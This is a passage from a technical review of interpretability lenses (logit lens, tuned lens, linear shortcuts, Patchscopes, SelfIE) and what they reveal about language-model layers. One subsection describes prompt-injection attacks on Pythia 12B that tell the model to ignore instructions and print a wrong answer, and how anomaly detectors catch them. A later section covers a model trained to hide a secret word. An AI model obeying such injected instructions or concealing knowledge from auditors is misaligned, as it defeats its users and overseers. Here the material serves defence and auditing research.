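Two outputs can change by the same amount in opposite ways, so Belrose and colleagues also compared the direction of the changes. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they replaced the part of an activation that lay along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from a randomly chosen text. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the resulting changes in the lens's log-probabilities and in the model's, giving more weight to tokens to which the model assigned higher probability. The similarity rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

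These experiments make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies mainly on features the model ignores. But they compare whole distributions averaged over many texts, so they don't test individual words in a readout. If "Mars" appears in a middle layer's readout, a correlation of 0.89 cannot show whether the model uses the planet to find the colour.

Belrose and colleagues tried using the lenses to edit models so that they would write less toxic text. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream, and a lens can translate that vector into words. They selected the vectors whose words were most toxic and set their multiples to zero. In OPT-125M, removing 20 vectors chosen with the tuned lens reduced the toxicity score of the model's text from 0.50 to 0.39, while removing 20 chosen with the logit lens reduced it to 0.43. Neither lens produced a significant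 reduction in any of the four other models tested.

### Detecting attacks from the path of a prediction

The way a prediction changes from layer to layer may be useful even when nobody reads the words. Belrose and colleagues applied this to prompt injection, an attack in which text from an untrusted source gives the model new instructions. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added message telling it to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

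For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability the lens gave each possible answer at every layer. They joined these numbers into one list and passed it to two standard anomaly detectors, which they had fitted only on normal prompts. A baseline without a lens measured how far a prompt's middle-layer activation was from those of normal prompts.

The table below gives the score of the better of the two detectors for each lens on six of the tasks. The score is the probability that the method rates a random attacked prompt as more anomalous than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

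| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline without a lens | Model's accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

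The tuned lens detected attacks perfectly or almost perfectly on five of the nine tasks, and it usually did better than the logit lens. But the baseline matched it on those five and did clearly worse only on ARC-Challenge, so most of these attacks were detectable without translating anything into words. Every attack used the same sentence apart from the wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who varied the wording to avoid detection.

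Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to test whether predictions settle at later layers on harder examples. They defined an example's prediction depth as the layer after which the top answer stops changing. To measure difficulty, they used 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B to find when in training the model settled on its answer to each example. Predictions tended to settle at later layers on examples that took longer to learn. With the tuned lens, this correlation was positive on all eleven tasks, and it was higher than with the logit lens on eight. On QQP, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

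### Linear shortcuts

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues described a simpler relative of the tuned lens at about the same time, in *Jump to Conclusions* (2023). They also fitted a matrix to each layer, but without a constant term and with a different target, the last activation h_L. They ran GPT-2 on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and took the activations at one random position in each. They then used linear regression to find the matrix A that minimised the squared distance between A h_l and h_L. The model's normal readout turned A h_l into words.

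Yom Din and colleagues point out that regression needs much less computation than training the tuned lens. However, regression's squared error counts differences in every coordinate of the final activation, even those that hardly affect the output, while the tuned lens's KL divergence counts only differences that change the predicted probabilities. Neither paper compares the two methods' accuracy, though both call for a comparison.

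Yom Din and colleagues measured how often the shortcut's top token was also the model's final choice. On the 48-layer GPT-2, the shortcut beat the logit lens by more than 20 percentage points at almost every layer up to layer 44. Even in early layers, it matched the final choice 28 to 45 per cent of the time, and its top token was among the model's ten most likely 62 to 82 per cent of the time. The contrast was sharper in BERT's first ten layers, where the logit lens scored close to zero and the shortcut scored between 8 and 52 per cent, depending on the layer and on how many of the model's top tokens counted as a match. The researchers also checked BERT's readouts by hand on 50 sentences and judged 85.4 per cent of the shortcut's top-five tokens grammatically plausible, against 52.8 per cent for the logit lens.

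The shortcuts were also meant to save computation by stopping a model early when its prediction already looks certain. At a target of 95 per cent agreement with the full model, a 24-layer GPT-2 could skip an average of 3.3 layers using the shortcuts and 1.4 using the logit lens.

*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) made the map even smaller by replacing the square matrix with two thin ones. The first compresses the activation to 1 per cent of its size, and the second expands it back. An activation of 1,600 numbers is compressed to 16, and the two matrices together contain 51,200 numbers instead of 2.56 million.

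### A map that may reach the answer before the model does

The documentation for FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* software describes the lens's readout as "the best prediction that can be made" from a middle layer's activation. That prediction may be better than any the model has computed by that layer.

In the earlier toy column, the state after layer 2 was (1.5, 0.5), and the logit lens ranked "Mars" first. Suppose the model has identified the planet but still needs layer 3 to look up the colour. A translator with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) would turn (1.5, 0.5) into (0, 2), which is the final state. The KL divergence from the final output would fall to zero, and "red" would replace "Mars" at the top. This lens would be perfect by the training objective, but it would hide the intermediate concept and make the colour appear one layer too early.

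A real translator has to work on every text, so it can't be tailored to one question, but it can combine clues by addition. Suppose an activation contains one direction for Mars and another for a question about colour. The translator could add one point each to "red" and "two" (the number of Mars's moons) for the Mars direction, and one point each to "red" and "blue" for the colour direction. "Red" would then score highest, with two points. If a Neptune direction added a point to "blue", the same translator would also give the right colour for Neptune, without any lookup by the later layers.

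Belrose and colleagues chose a training target that addresses a related worry, that a probe might learn facts the model never learned. This target doesn't help here, because the model did learn that Mars is red, but the fact hasn't entered the computation by layer 2.

The causal experiments can't exclude such a shortcut either. Erasing the Mars direction would lower the score of "red" in the lens's output. It would also lower that score in the model's output, because the later layers derive the colour from the planet. Both effects could be large and point the same way, so a lens that skipped the step could still pass both tests. The 2026 paper on the Jacobian lens reports that the tuned lens does skip intermediate steps.

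The same doubt applies to Yom Din and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-2 and BERT often predict the final output in early layers. Their regression shows that a linear map can often predict the output from an early activation, but the map may have performed part of the computation itself. This matters a great deal for finding out when the model arrived at its answer, or what it computed on the way, but not for stopping a model early, which only requires the prediction to be accurate.

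## Following facts, languages and errors through the layers, 2022 to 2025

Researchers kept using the logit lens after the tuned lens appeared, partly because a lens trained to anticipate a model's answer is poorly suited to finding out how the model reaches it. The logit lens has not been trained to supply missing steps. Researchers used it to follow facts, languages and mistakes through the layers. Some studies only read activations, while others also changed something in the model to see whether the output changed too.

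### Projecting the weights onto the vocabulary

W_U can score any vector that has as many numbers as the residual stream, including vectors stored in the model's weights. Among these are value vectors, the fixed vectors whose multiples a feed-forward block's neurons add to the stream:

F(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_n v_n

Only the coefficients m_i depend on the text. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) multiplied value vectors by W_U to see which words each one promotes. They took ten random vectors per layer from a 12-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, 280 in all. Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for each vector and noted any pattern that at least four tokens shared. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

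In GPT-2, 37 per cent of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55 and 23 per cent. People evidently find patterns in random lists too, so the gap between the model and random figures matters more than the percentages themselves. The output of a whole block was harder to interpret than its parts. Excluding punctuation and very common words, only 12 per cent of the output's top tokens in GPT-2 fitted a pattern.

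Besides annotating value vectors, Geva and colleagues changed how strongly some of them acted. They had found that feed-forward blocks mostly promote favoured words and seldom suppress others, and reasoned that strengthening harmless words should crowd out toxic ones. They picked ten value vectors whose top projected words included ones like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3, a fairly high value. On 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When an automatic toxicity grader chose the ten vectors instead, the share fell only to 52.7 per cent. For well-chosen vectors, then, the projected words can be used to predict the effect of strengthening a vector, but this doesn't establish what the vector does at its normal strength.

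*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the projection to all of a model's weight matrices. The matrix an attention head uses to move information maps one residual-stream vector to another, so one can use it to score pairs of tokens. In the toy model, the row of W_U for "Mars" is (1, 0). Suppose a head's matrix turns this into (0, 1), which has an inner product of 1 with the row for "red", 0 with "Mars" and −1 with "the". When this head attends to a state that resembles the row for "Mars", it promotes "red".

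In a 24-layer GPT-2, Dar and colleagues found heads whose highest-scoring pairs concerned gender, geography or parts of words. They selected these examples by hand from 384 heads, and their only evidence is their reading of the pairs. The method also assumes that a state representing a token resembles that token's row of W_U. This is somewhat doubtful, because GPT-2 Small's first layer writes a second version of each token, which later layers use instead of the original.

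Two further experiments gave mixed results. After fine-tuning a smaller GPT-2 to classify film reviews, Dar and colleagues projected the changes in its weights and often found words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The exceptions were the weights that write directly to the residual stream, where the projection should work best. They also tested whether the fine-tuned model's layers could use activations from the larger GPT-2. They converted these activations into vocabulary scores, converted the scores into the fine-tuned model's coordinates, and had its last three layers classify the reviews. Three of eleven attempts reached about 70 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50, and the other eight did not clearly beat chance.

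### When a later layer erases the word

Direct logit attribution applies the same projection to a component's output on a particular run. A head that outputs h contributes W_U[k] · h to the logit of token k, where W_U[k] is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses this to find the components that contribute most to a correct or incorrect prediction.

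Although the contributions add up to the final logit, an individual one can be misleading. Suppose an early head adds (0, 1.5) to the toy model's state on every text, and a later head reads this output and adds (0, −1.5). The later head is only removing the early head's output, but attribution gives the early head 1.5 points for "red" and the later head −1.5, as if one promoted the colour and the other suppressed it.

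Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found attention heads in a four-layer model removing most of an earlier head's output. They projected the residual stream onto the output of one first-layer head to measure how much of that output remained at each later point. The proportion stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction. When the researchers removed the first-layer head's output from what these six heads read, the proportion stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to that output in particular.

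They then built prompts on which attribution gave the early head a large role. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". According to the attribution, the early head favoured "bottom" over "top". But this attribution hardly changed when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, in 300 variations, so the head can't have inferred "bottom" from the prompt. The same replacement greatly changed the attributions of four other heads that had scored highly.

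This evidence comes from interventions, but only on one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over prompts with different correct answers and checking them with activation patching. The logit lens has the same weakness when applied between the two layers, because it reads the early head's output before the later layer removes it.

### Does Llama-2 think in English?

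Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was almost 90 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. They avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final output, which could have removed any English they were looking for.

The main experiment used 139 Chinese words that are each a single token in Llama-2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation. In the translation task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese equivalents, then a fifth French word such as "fleur", and the model had to supply 花 ("flower"). In another task, the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence. At each layer, the researchers recorded the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English counterpart at the last position.

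In the first half of the layers, the readout was close to uniform over the vocabulary, and neither word had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply. The probability of the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook that of the English word, and rose steeply in the last five layers. This happened in all three sizes of Llama-2, with 32, 40 and 80 layers, and the results for German, French and Russian were similar.

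Wendler and colleagues favour the explanation that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to others. They prefer this to the claim, in a news report they quote, that such a machine "thinks in English" and translates at the last moment, though their results seem to confirm that claim. They point to a measure of how closely a state aligns with the vocabulary's directions, on which a typical token's own vector would score 100 per cent. When the largest model translated into Chinese, the states scored only about 20 per cent until layer 70, then rose to 30 per cent as Chinese became dominant. The lens therefore missed most of what the middle states contained.

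A small example shows how a state containing no English could still give an English readout. Suppose the first number in a state represents language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and the second represents the concept of a flower. The row of W_U for "flower" is (−1, 3) and the row for 花 is (2, 2), so the English word is more strongly tied to the concept. The state (0, 1), which contains the concept but no language, gives "flower" a score of 3 and 花 a score of 2. If a later layer adds (1, 0) to select Chinese, the scores become 2 and 4.

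The study only reads the model's layers, without intervening on them, and the results fit both explanations. The obvious intervention, removing the component along "flower", might not settle the matter either. It would change (0, 1) to (0.3, 0.1) and cut the score of 花 from 2 to 0.8. The Chinese answer would then seem to depend on an English word, although the removed component was part of the concept.

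Vocabulary may also contribute to the pattern, because the lens can only return tokens and many non-English words have no token of their own. Only 13 per cent of the Russian words in the study were single tokens, compared with 43 per cent of the German and 55 per cent of the French. When the task was to repeat a word, Chinese rose alongside English or faster, while English still came first in the other languages. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is less pronounced when a language has its own tokens. Vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese words were all single tokens and the English phase still appeared in translation and gap-filling.

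### Looking for the middle step of a two-step question

To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model could first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother, Lula. It could also have memorised a direct connection between the song and her name. Several studies in 2024 looked for the intermediate concept, here Stevie Wonder, to try to distinguish the two possibilities.

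In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) built 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types. To test the first step, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the score of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller" and checked whether the score fell. This test only reads the model's intermediate layers, but comparing the two prompts rules out the possibility that the name scores well with any prompt.

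To test the second step, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the singer's score fastest. They then checked whether a tiny change in that direction would bring the model's prediction closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each test succeeded at the best layer. Chance is 50 per cent.

| Llama-2 model | First step: right song raises the singer's score | Second step: raising the singer's score brings the two predictions closer |
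|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 64% |
| 13B | 72% | 65% |
| 70B | 78% | 61% |

Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second. The smallest model passed both tests together on at most 46 per cent of prompts, where chance is 25 per cent. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between types of question. With the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed a stricter threshold of 64 per cent for both steps together, equivalent to 80 per cent on each.

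The second test records only the sign of an effect, so a negligible improvement counts as much as a large one. It also changes only one layer, and Yang and colleagues note that a model might spread the same computation over several layers and positions. Their figures may therefore underestimate how often Llama-2 takes the intermediate step.

In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) read the last position instead, in Llama-2-7B and a 3B model. On average, the intermediate concept's probability peaked at an earlier layer than the answer's. But their plot rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1, so it shows the order of the peaks but not how probable either word was. *CryptoX* (2025) reports a similar order on knowledge questions that a model first has to translate, again based only on readings.

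The readings also suggested why models fail. Li and colleagues examined 200 two-step questions, and on 36 per cent of them the model answered only the first step. When asked for the head of state of the artist ORLAN's country of citizenship, it said "France". The intermediate concept, France, appeared in the middle layers, but more weakly than when the question named it directly. In another example, the intermediate concept appeared only at the last layer, too late for any further step.

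To test for a causal role, Li and colleagues lowered the decoded logits of the intermediate concept's tokens to the minimum in the vocabulary and tried to keep all the other logits unchanged. They calculated the new activation from the old one:

h* = h + (v* − v) W_U (W_Uᵀ W_U)⁻¹

Here v is the row of logits that the lens gives, one per token, and v* is the row of desired logits. The model's remaining layers then ran on h*. Making this change between layers 15 and 20 reduced the probability of the correct final answer. Doing the same to randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

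The formula can't produce exactly the desired logits, because Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 4,096 numbers in each activation. It gives the closest match, which also changes the scores of related words. Erasing "association football" could therefore remove some of the direct evidence for "England", just as removing "flower" lowered the score of 花. Erasing random tokens doesn't control for this, but erasing a different sport associated with England might.

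A second intervention came closer to testing whether the model uses the intermediate concept. Li and colleagues edited one attention matrix so that, at the last position of a two-step question, it produced the output it normally gives when the question names that concept. Before the edit, the model gave "France" as the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective invented by the American writer Edgar Allan Poe. The edit corrected this answer. It also changed the city where the creator died from "Paris" to "Baltimore, Maryland", as would be expected if the model had switched from Dupin to Poe, although the editing example had asked only about the country. On average, the relative gain in the correct answer's probability was 127 per cent on such related questions, compared with 1,700 per cent on the edited ones. The swap experiments with the Jacobian lens in 2026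 tested more directly whether replacing an intermediate concept changes the answer.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues took more care to exclude shortcuts in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They started with 82,020 questions and discarded those that a model could still answer with part of the question missing. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" doesn't need to identify John Lennon to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

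They read activations mainly with Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into another prompt and lets the model describe it in words. Across six models, Patchscopes recovered the intermediate concept at the end of the phrase describing it in 41 to 78 per cent of cases. In the 40-layer Llama-2, when the model answered correctly, the concept first appeared at layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last position around layer 17. In the early layers, the concept was often missing from the top tokens of the vocabulary projection even though Patchscopes could recover it. A word may therefore become readable with the logit lens many layers after the model identified the concept.

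Biran and colleagues suspected that some answers fail because the model finishes the first step after the layers that store the second fact. To test this, they copied an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position, which gave the model another pass through the layers in between. This corrected up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, which shows that the information for the right answer was often available. But they tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any pair worked, so 66 per cent is an upper limit on what the method could repair.

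### Correct answers that the last layers discard

A model can find the right answer in its middle layers and still give a wrong one. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) examines prompts that contain incorrect demonstrations, such as film reviews with the wrong labels, followed by a new case. Models tend to imitate the errors. Using the logit lens, the study found that on such prompts the last layers made predictions less accurate than they had been in the middle layers, which it calls overthinking.

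The study also intervened on the model. It identified a small number of attention heads that attend to the earlier demonstrations and copy their false labels. Ablating these heads did not hurt performance when the demonstrations were correct, and it recovered a significant part of the accuracy lost to false ones, which shows that the heads contribute to the error.

Whether this counts as a malfunction depends on the task. A model trained to continue text should often follow the pattern in front of it, even if the pattern is false. The last layers' answer may therefore be the better prediction of what comes next in the document, even though the middle layers' answer is more accurate about the film.

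DoLa, a decoding method that Chuang, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on the opposite assumption, that factual knowledge gains influence in the later layers. At each step, it chooses an earlier layer whose readout differs strongly from the final prediction, then favours tokens whose probability has grown between the two. Each token's score is

log p_final(token) − log p_early(token)

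Between layers 2 and 3 of the toy column, "Mars" fell from 0.72 to 0.12 and "red" rose from 0.26 to 0.87. Their scores are about −1.8 and 1.2, so "red" leads "Mars" by more than it does in the final prediction alone. But a nonsense token that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would score 4.6, higher than "red". DoLa therefore considers only tokens that are reasonably probable at the last layer.

Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised the LLaMA models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 12 to 17 percentage points. DoLa changes how the output word is chosen but doesn't alter the activations. The gains show that the change between layers is useful for choosing a word, but not that the model itself makes that comparison. They are also consistent with the results on overthinking. The late layers may add facts when the question is ordinary and false labels when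 the prompt is full of them, so neither the middle nor the end of the stack is reliably closer to the truth.

### Long contexts and secret words

The layer at which an answer appears also depends on where the answer is in the prompt. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, Kongmanee (2025) tested a 12-layer GPT-2 on questions accompanied by three or five documents, only one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last. Kongmanee used the logit lens to record the layer at which the correct token first became the top prediction and the layer after which it remained so. The gap between these layers was largest when the relevant document was in the middle, particularly in longer contexts.

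Kongmanee concludes that the model needs more refinement in such cases. That conclusion rests on readings alone, from preliminary experiments on a small, old model, and the wider gap could just as easily reflect weaker evidence for the answer as extra work. The result is still a reason to be cautious about claims that a model settles a kind of question at a particular layer, since rearranging the same documents can change that layer.

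In most of these studies, the model was free to say the word that the lens revealed. In *Towards Eliciting Latent Knowledge from LLMs with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to keep a word secret. As in the party game Taboo, the model gives hints about the word but never says it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was trained on.

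The researchers tried to recover the word by questioning the model and by examining its activations with the logit lens and with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of learned features. Both approaches worked in this simple setting. The logit-lens result is only a reading, but the researchers had chosen the word, so they could check whether the reading was correct. They needed only to find the word, not to show that it caused the hints. Auditing an ordinary model would be harder, because the auditor would have no list of secrets to compare against and no guarantee that the secret is a single word.

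## First attempts to read beyond the next word, 2023 to 2025

The logit lens and the tuned lens score words only as candidates for the next position, although later positions can also use the same activation through attention. In the prompt "The colour of the fourth planet from the sun is", an accurate next-token readout at "planet" would show "from", even if the activation also contained Mars and a later attention head copied it to "is" to help predict the colour. From 2023, researchers tried to recover this other content, at first by predicting words further ahead and then by having a language model describe an activation in sentences.

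### Four tokens from one activation

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how well a single activation predicts what a model will write several tokens later. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they wanted to know whether the activation at "in" already indicates "York", before the model has written "New".

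They compared two kinds of linear map with two kinds of transplant:

- A linear map to the vocabulary turns the activation directly into scores for the token at a chosen distance.
- A linear map to a later state predicts the last layer's activation at the later position, and the model's own readout turns that into words. This extends the tuned lens from later layers to later positions.
- The fixed-prompt method runs the model on an unrelated phrase, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". It replaces the activation at the phrase's last token with the one under study, at the same layer, and lets the remaining layers run.
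- The learned-prompt method does the same, but with ten trained vectors in place of the phrase. Training adjusts these vectors so that the output matches what the model predicted in the original context, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer, as reported in *Future Lens*. A prediction counts as correct if it matches GPT-J's own top-ranked token for that position.

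| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Linear map to a later state | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 14.7% |
| Common word pairs (baseline) | – | 20.1% | – | – |

The baseline is a bigram model, which predicts from the pairs of tokens that occur together in 900,000 documents. The learned prompt was more than twice as accurate as this baseline on the second token. However, both prompt methods also received the real intervening tokens. When the target was "York", for example, the input already included "New", and a language model can often predict "York" from that alone. This probably explains why the fixed prompt did better on the fourth token than on the second. A stricter baseline would use the same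 prompt and intervening tokens but transplant an unrelated activation.

The linear maps received only the activation, so their accuracies of 29.2 and 27.5 per cent are cleaner evidence that the activation contains some information about the second token. The margin over the baseline is modest, and there is no baseline for the third and fourth tokens. The test also covered only 1,000 positions, all chosen because GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. These positions probably come from more predictable text, so accuracy on ordinary text may be lower.

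The learned prompt predicted the second token best from layer 14, in the middle of the stack, whereas next-token accuracy peaked at the last layer. Information about later words therefore seems easiest to recover before the last layers, which mainly predict the next word. Accuracy was also much higher when the model was confident, at 95 per cent when its confidence was above 90 per cent and 26 per cent when it was below 30. The prompt predicted names that spanned several tokens, which a model might have memorised as a unit, no more accurately than other text.

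Pal and colleagues used the learned prompt to draw a grid like nostalgebraist's, with four tokens in each cell. For "Marty McFly from", the early layers at "from" gave places such as "Australia", and a late layer gave "Back to the Future". At "Marty", some layers gave the surname "McDonough", which was reasonable because the model hadn't yet processed "McFly". Many other cells contained stock phrases such as "and the other", which may reflect what GPT-J writes by default after the learned prompt more than what the activation encodes.

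### Preparation or by-product

A model could contain information about later words for two different reasons, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, set out to separate. Training minimises the sum of the prediction errors at all positions. The computation at position i affects the error at i and, through attention, the error at every later position j. The gradient that adjusts the weights therefore contains a term for each of these positions:

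Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∂(error at j) / ∂(weights as used at i)

The terms with j greater than i reward the model for storing information at position i that will help later, even if it is useless or slightly harmful at position i. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. Under their alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

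Their test trains a model without the terms where j is greater than i, a method they call myopic training. Later positions can still read earlier activations, but their errors no longer influence how the model learns to compute those activations. If a myopic model predicts about as well as a normal one, breadcrumbs are enough.

Wu and colleagues first built a task that requires a model to prepare for later answers. The input is a series of random numbers x_n. The correct answer at position n is usually x_n, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. The sine of the current number never helps with the current answer, but a small model that computes each sine as the number arrives won't have to compute ten at once later.

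A normally trained two-layer transformer learned to do this. A linear probe could recover sin(10x_n) after the first layer, and the probe couldn't have calculated the sine itself because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship. The model calculated the sines even when p was 0.01, although about 90 per cent of them (0.99 to the tenth power) would then never be needed. Its error, scaled by p, was 0.096, while the myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

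Ordinary language gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch in several ways and measured the average prediction error:

| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Without access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier text lowered the error by 2.05, and the myopic model kept 1.93 of that reduction, or 94 per cent. The researchers also trained a model to predict only the next token, using the finished normal model's activations for earlier positions. Its error was 3.26, so helping later positions raises the normal model's error at the current position by only about 0.02. At this model size, breadcrumbs explain most of what later positions gain from earlier ones.

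The gap between normal and myopic training widened with size in the Pythia models, from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion. Wu and colleagues started these runs from normally trained models and continued training on 64-token passages. Some of the gap could reflect the difficulty of undoing what the larger models had already learned, and 64 tokens leave little room to prepare for distant tokens. Still, the trend is a reason not to assume the GPT-2 result holds for much larger models.

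Either explanation can account for a lens that reads future words correctly. To predict "Back" after "Marty McFly from", GPT-J has to identify the film, and the film's title also determines "to the Future". So a lens can recover the whole title from an activation even if the model computed that activation only to predict "Back".

Even pre-caching is not planning in the usual sense. The small transformer stores a sine because doing so reduced errors in training, not to produce a particular later output. To demonstrate planning, researchers would have to show that a word the model is going to produce influences the words before it, as they later tried to do with the Jacobian lens in rhyming verse.

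### Asking a model to describe its own activations

The fixed-prompt transplant can do more than predict upcoming tokens, because the model may answer a question about the activation if the surrounding prompt asks one. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) turned this into the general method that Biran and colleagues later used to look for intermediate concepts. The method takes an activation from a source prompt and inserts it at any layer and position while the same model, or a different one, processes a second prompt, which can be about anything. The logit lens is the special case that inserts the activation, unchanged, at the last layer.

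One such prompt gives examples of repetition, such as "cat → cat; seven → seven; ?", and puts the activation in place of the question mark. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, from layer 10 onwards, this recovered the model's final top token more often than the logit lens or a tuned lens did. (The tuned lens in this comparison was fitted by regression, much like Yom Din and colleagues' shortcuts.)

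Ghandeharioun and colleagues used another prompt to extract facts. They took GPT-J's activation for "States" from ordinary sentences about the United States, inserted it after "The largest city in", and checked whether "New York City" appeared in the next 20 tokens. This method was significantly more accurate than a trained probe on six of twelve such tasks and significantly less accurate on one. In naming companies' chief executives, it scored 47.8 per cent and the probe 5.0 per cent. The comparison favoured the new method, because it succeeded if insertion at any layer produced the answer, whereas only the probe's single answer counted. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing the probe.

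Descriptions improve on a word list most clearly in the early layers, where the logit lens shows little. Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked Vicuna 13B to describe its activation at the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales". From layers 1 and 2 it wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits the word "Wales" on its own. From layer 5 it described a title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales. From layer 6 it named Diana, gave her dates, and mentioned her beauty and humanitarian work. The sequence suggests that the model combines the words of the name over several layers, starting with the last.

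*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), which appeared at about the same time, works in a similar way. It gave Llama-2-70B-Chat a message made of five placeholder tokens, followed by the beginning of a reply that promised to summarise the message. It replaced the placeholders with an activation at layer 3, and the model wrote a summary of the activation. Neither method requires training.

Chen and colleagues tested the accuracy of *SelfIE* on short text-adventure games generated by a program, so they knew the true state of every object. The model had to choose between a true and a false description of an object. It was right in 60 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time, so a single description is far from reliable. Smaller models also often picked neither option, as the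 7B model did in 27 per cent of its answers, compared with 4 per cent for the 70B model.

### Where the extra words come from

Diana's dates illustrate a weakness of these methods. The activation at layer 6 may only identify her, while the layers that run after the insertion supply the dates. Similarly, the model might have retrieved New York as the largest city in the United States only in response to the second prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this later computation can add information, so the activation may not have contained everything in the description. The method does rule out help from the rest of the source prompt, because the second run doesn't include that text.

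The placeholder can also affect the description. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted activations at later layers, the earlier layers had already processed the placeholder "x", and the words that followed could attend to the results. They suggest this as one reason their descriptions became less accurate after about layer 5. Using a larger model to describe a smaller one's activations generally improved the descriptions, but some of the added detail could have come from the larger model's own knowledge. Goswami and Bompilwar point out that when a description makes no sense, it is hard to tell whether the source model, the describing model or the prompt is at fault. They suggest trying several describing models.

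Language models also tend to keep writing. Chen and colleagues give the example "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", in which the activation may account for only the first two words. They therefore score each token by how much the activation raises its probability, given the description so far:

score = P(token | description so far, with the activation) − P(token | description so far, without it)

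The score shows whether a word depends on the activation, but not whether the activation already contained what the word expresses. A word like "tourist" would score low if it were almost as likely without the activation. "Everest" might also score low, because it often follows "Mount" anyway, even though the activation specified the mountain. In a description that began "the highest mountain", "highest" could score well because the activation identified Everest, even though the later layers supplied the fact about its height.

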